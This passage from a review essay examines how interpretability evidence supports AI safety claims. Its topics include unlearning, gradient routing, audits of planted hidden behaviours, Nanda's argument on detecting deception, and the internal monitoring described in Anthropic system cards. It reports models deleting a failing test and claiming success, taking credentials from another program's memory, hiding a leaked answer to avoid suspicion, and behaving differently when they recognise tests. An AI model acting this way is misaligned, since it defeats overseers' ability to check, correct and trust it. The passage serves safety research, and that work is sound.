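Later studies have narrowed the conclusion without overturning it. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argued that the way researchers locate a fact matters. Causal tracing finds places that restore the right output, whereas they edited only the components that retrieve facts about a subject. These edits held up better than edits placed by output-based methods when the format of the question changed, and they had fewer side effects. So knowing the mechanism helped most with robustness and side effects, which a simple success rate does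 not measure.

Shone and Dunlap found that facts are spread over many readable neurons, which may explain why no single place is necessarily the right one to edit. The model recalls a fact through several paths, so someone who edits one may leave the others intact. Knowing all the paths should help an editor more than knowing a single location, but the edit would be larger and might disturb related facts that use the same neurons.

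Whole capabilities may be easier to locate than single facts. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that particular capabilities depend on small sets of attention heads, and that ablating these heads removes or changes the capability. The paper ablates heads to locate capabilities, and distinguishes this from reliably removing knowledge. Ablating the right heads can stop a model from doing a task, but it won't make the model do the task differently, which is a harder kind of control.

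### Deciding in advance where a capability goes

It is hard to remove a capability completely from a finished model. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. With gradient routing, developers choose before training where in the model the knowledge will go, so they don't have to search for it afterwards.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*. Developers first set aside a small part of the network for the knowledge they may want to remove, and label some of the training text that contains it. If the subject is biology, training should then treat the two parts of the network differently whenever a labelled biology text comes up:

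change to the removable weights = the normal update

change to the other weights = 0

After training, the developers delete the removable part. They know which part to delete because they chose it, even if nobody can explain what happens inside it.

Developers could also filter out the biology texts before training, which is simpler. But labels are never perfect, and a model can learn from any text the filter misses. With gradient routing, some of that knowledge should still end up in the removable part. Once this part has learned to predict biology, it tends to help predict unlabelled biology texts too, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

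*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested SGTM, a later form of gradient routing, by using it to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. A good method should raise the model's prediction loss on biology without raising it on anything else, so the paper measured the loss on general knowledge and, separately, on subjects close to biology, where unintended damage is more likely. SGTM gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than the other forms of gradient routing.

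The routing method made a large difference. The original version blocks the training signal as it passes through the activations, so biology texts can still change the down projections in the MLP layers. SGTM instead blocks the updates to the weights. The original version also wasted a lot of computing power. A model trained on lightly filtered data reached about the same loss after only 20% of its training as the original version did by the end.

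Gradient routing gives people a definite part to remove, and they can measure how much performance the model loses without it. Like sparse training, it shapes the model during training instead of untangling it afterwards. But someone has to name the capability and label examples of it in advance. People can recognise biology in a text, whereas a tendency to deceive might develop from many ordinary texts that no one would think to label. Developers would then have to search the finished model for it.

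## What circuit evidence can and cannot support in a claim of control

When researchers change a model's behaviour by acting on a circuit, they show that the change works on the prompts they tried. A developer who says that a model is under control is claiming much more, and each further claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What published work has reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
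| The change works on the tested prompts | The predicted effect, which random changes of the same size do not produce | Many examples of the effect, such as the swap that made Claude answer "Sacramento", but fewer random comparisons |
| Researchers know its side effects | Measurements on ordinary text and on closely related text | A few edits, such as the one for emoticons |
| It holds on unlike inputs | Tests on kinds of input that played no part in designing it | Some narrow tasks, such as removing gender from the classifier of professions |
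| It survives further training | The same tests after more training, including training meant to undo the change | Some methods for removing knowledge |
| No other route produces the behaviour | A search that would probably have found another route | Only networks small enough to test exhaustively |

Whether an intervention survives further training matters because developers rarely stop training a model when an interpretability study ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an attempt to explain how the model's misbehaviour changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The effects of individual features on behaviour also often changed. A steering vector that suppresses a behaviour in one version of a model may therefore do something else in the next. Methods for removing knowledge have lasted better. Guo and colleagues,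 for example, found that edits aimed at the mechanism for recalling facts resisted attempts to reteach the model those facts.

Ruling out other routes to the same behavior is even harder, partly because other components can compensate when one is disabled (self-repair). Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit in their XOR networks, but nobody can do that for a language model.

### Showing that something is absent

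One good demonstration can show that a mechanism exists. Lindsey and colleagues showed that Claude can get from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, and the error nodes in their graph barely weakened that conclusion. To show that no other route exists, they would have had to account for everything else that affects the answer, including the error nodes.

Behavior that an explanation leaves out therefore most weakens claims that something is absent from a model, even if the explanation has a high average score. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts a model's output on all but one token in 10,000, and the model does something harmful on one token in a million. There would be 100 times as many unexplained tokens as harmful ones, so every harmful case could be among the unexplained tokens.

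In one training task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Anthropic's researchers looked for signs that the model was taking a grader into account. They found no SAE feature for this, but a second tool, an activation verbalizer, produced descriptions that mentioned grading on about 10% of the tokens.

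An activation verbalizer is a version of the model trained to describe a token's activations in words. Anthropic warns that it can invent details, but trusts it here because the same idea appeared on so many tokens. Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned a feature for that idea. The task's instructions had mentioned a reward for passing the tests, so it makes sense that the model would represent grading. The researchers did not test whether this representation affected the model's behavior. Still, someone who had only the SAE might have concluded that the model wasn't representing a grader.

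In another case, the researchers did draw a conclusion from inactive features. The model was not supposed to read certain database records, but it wrote a search that was too broad and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggested to the researchers that it saw the records by accident. They are probably right, since the model was debugging something else at the time, but the deleted test shows why inactive features are weak evidence. The features were more informative later, when the model submitted the leaked answer with a deliberately widened margin of error and features for avoiding suspicion were active.

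### Nanda's argument about deceptive AI

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, May 2025) rejects the argument that examining a model's internals is the best hope of detecting deception. Some people believe this, as Nanda once did, because they think a capable deceptive model could produce whatever answers people want but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. Nanda agrees that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but argues that interpretability has equally serious ones. Its tools make errors, superposition complicates their results, and researchers who find no deception circuit can't tell whether they missed one. Nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99%.

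Nanda therefore expects neither approach to protect against superintelligence with high reliability, meaning roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Nanda is less sure what would happen if many AI systems worked on interpretability, since they might find better methods or inspect every feature in detail.

Internal evidence could still be one of several layers of protection. Others might include reading the model's written reasoning, questioning many copies separately to look for inconsistencies, and setting up situations that tempt a deceptive model to reveal itself. Adding a layer helps only if it catches cases the others miss. If one monitor misses 10% of deceptive acts, another misses 20%, and their failures are independent, together they miss 2%. If the second misses everything the first misses, together they still miss 10%.

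One commenter proposed a way around the problem of proving that something is absent from a model. If researchers understood 99.9% of the model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever the rest might contain. Another replied that no explanation so far accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model that it covered. Nanda doubted that even 99.9% would be enough, because the exact values of feature activations might carry information that their labels omit, and many parts that make sense separately might combine in unexpected ways.

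A commenter who works on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they are trying to cause harm, agreed with most of the essay but thought it relied too much on written reasoning. The commenter's concern was that the most dangerous models may reason in ways that people can't read. This objection looks stronger now than it did in 2025 because, as Lindsey reported, newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Evidence from inside the models is therefore more valuable, but this doesn't make it more reliable.

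Another objection is that companies train their products heavily to sound friendly, so a product's answers may reveal less about it than a research model's do. If so, experiments on research models may overstate how well behavioural tests work on products. This is a good reason to want internal evidence as well, as long as developers don't also train the model to look harmless when its internals are examined.

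A commenter on Nanda's essay argues, more optimistically, that developers need to know only whether deception is high and rising or low and falling from one generation of models to the next. That would be much easier than compiling a complete list of a model's mechanisms, but a falling measurement could mean either that models deceive less or that the tool detects less of their deception.

### Searching for planted behaviours

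Researchers can estimate how much a search would miss by planting behaviours in models and asking others to find them. In one exercise, four teams investigated a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how training scored its answers. Three teams found the objective. The fourth team, which could question the model but had neither its weights nor its training data, did not find it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent as the investigator, because human teams can't repeat a search once they know the answer. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flattered every user, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train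 each model not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which had a second model write varied passages for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. This tool and the next two best worked by changing what the agent sent to the target model, without examining its internals. SAEs gave little benefit overall, and steering the target model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have.

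The SAEs did help in one case, where models were sceptical of AI regulation when they discussed specific laws. Among the models that were easiest to audit, SAE features raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, though two of the tools that work from outside the model raised it to 15. In another case, the hidden behaviour was faking solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE found closely related features, for the format of such problems, but the agent asked general questions about programming and missed the behaviour. Some of the SAEs' poor results may therefore be due to how the agent used them.

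These success rates show how little an unsuccessful search proves. Let p be the chance, before the audit, that a model has a hidden behaviour, and let d be the share of such behaviours that the audit would find. If the audit finds nothing, and never raises a false alarm, the remaining chance is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour, and the audit finds such behaviours 58% of the time, an audit that finds nothing lowers that chance only to about 4.5%. On the hardest group of models, which had learned from conversations and been trained not to confess by the more effective method, the average success rate was 22.2%. At that rate, the chance is still 8%. To lower it to 0.1%, the audit would have to find more than 99% of hidden behaviours.

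A stronger investigator would probably do better than Claude Haiku 4.5, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that develop more diffusely. The internal tools they tested read or changed activations but didn't trace connections between parts of the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a circuit would have helped.

### Internal evidence in release assessments

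Anthropic's assessments of its models show how a developer uses such evidence when deciding what to release. In the assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier, a simple steering vector did more than SAEs. The company used a wider range of methods on Claude Mythos Preview, including SAE features, vectors for emotions and personality traits, and activation verbalizers. It sometimes estimated how strongly individual features affected the output, as researchers do when choosing the nodes of a circuit. But the published analysis relies on separate features, directions and descriptions, and does not trace the connections that would make up a circuit.

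During post-training, the researchers monitored features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. They flagged a transcript when one of these features was more active than in 99% of a reference set, used Claude to sort the results, and read the most worrying cases themselves. They found, for example, that the model had searched the file system for a task's scoring criteria. Such findings sometimes led the company to fix problems in training. The company did not train the model on the feature readings, which could have taught it to avoid detection.

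The researchers also used steering to test what the features do. In one session, the model lacked the credentials it needed to submit a code change, so it searched another program's memory for them. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model did the task by ordinary means. When they strengthened it, the model also searched less, but because it more often called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering increased misbehaviour and stronger steering reduced it. The feature's label seems accurate, but a developer could not have worked out from it whether to strengthen or suppress the feature, or by how much.

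Researchers also tested whether Claude Mythos Preview behaved well only because it recognised tests. The activation verbalizer and the model's written text together showed awareness of being tested in 7.6% of its turns in automated audits, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary coding sessions within the company. In the audits, the model mostly didn't mention this awareness. The researchers then steered an early version of the model against three vectors related to testing and monitoring. The control vectors came from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

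Steering against awareness of tests moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without it, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. This is evidence that the good results didn't depend entirely on the model recognising tests. But the method can only reduce the forms of awareness that its vectors capture. A second way of measuring awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the researchers may have missed some of it.

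Internal evidence seems to have influenced the overall risk ratings less than behaviour did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports internal signs that the model recognises some of its reckless actions as transgressions while it carries them out. The company still rated the risk from misalignment as very low. When it raised the rating to low for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it cited incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which are evidence of behaviour, rather than a finding about the model's internals.

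An outside review, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that some of Anthropic's verdicts on that model are more confident than its methods justify. One concern is that the evaluators come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern could apply to activation verbalizers, because Anthropic made the one for Claude Mythos Preview from an earlier version of that model.

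The preference for simpler tools is partly practical. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces a method for turning activations into text, states that the outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes are "a really simple, really boring technique" that works. A probe can flag a suspicious transcript without explaining how the model produced it, and the flag is often enough for an investigator to know where to look.

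### Sparse models for safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Gao and colleagues propose supporting safety cases with the sparse models mentioned earlier. Each is bridged to a dense model and covers a single subject, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking.

Gao and colleagues did not build such a model, and no one built one in the later studies of sparse training described above. The bridges Gao and colleagues built connect four-layer models and handle quotation marks and colons in Python.

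Building a sparse model of deception would involve two problems that these tests avoid. The training text would have to include the situations in which the dense model deceives, and developers may not know what those are. The sparse model would also have to reproduce the dense model's reasoning, not just its answers. Gao and colleagues accept that ablation tests this imperfectly, and think full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. They also found that in circuits for harder tasks, concepts are often still spread across nodes that have other functions, and deception would probably be harder than any of their tasks.

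Refusal looks like a better place to start, because researchers can easily collect requests that a model refuses and jailbreaks that get round the refusal. Amodei hoped that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically. A sparse model of refusal could test a more modest version of that hope. If its circuit revealed new jailbreaks that also worked on the dense model, as the bracket circuit revealed new errors, developers would have good evidence that the circuit captures part of how the dense model refuses. They could block those jailbreaks, but would need other evidence to claim that none remained.
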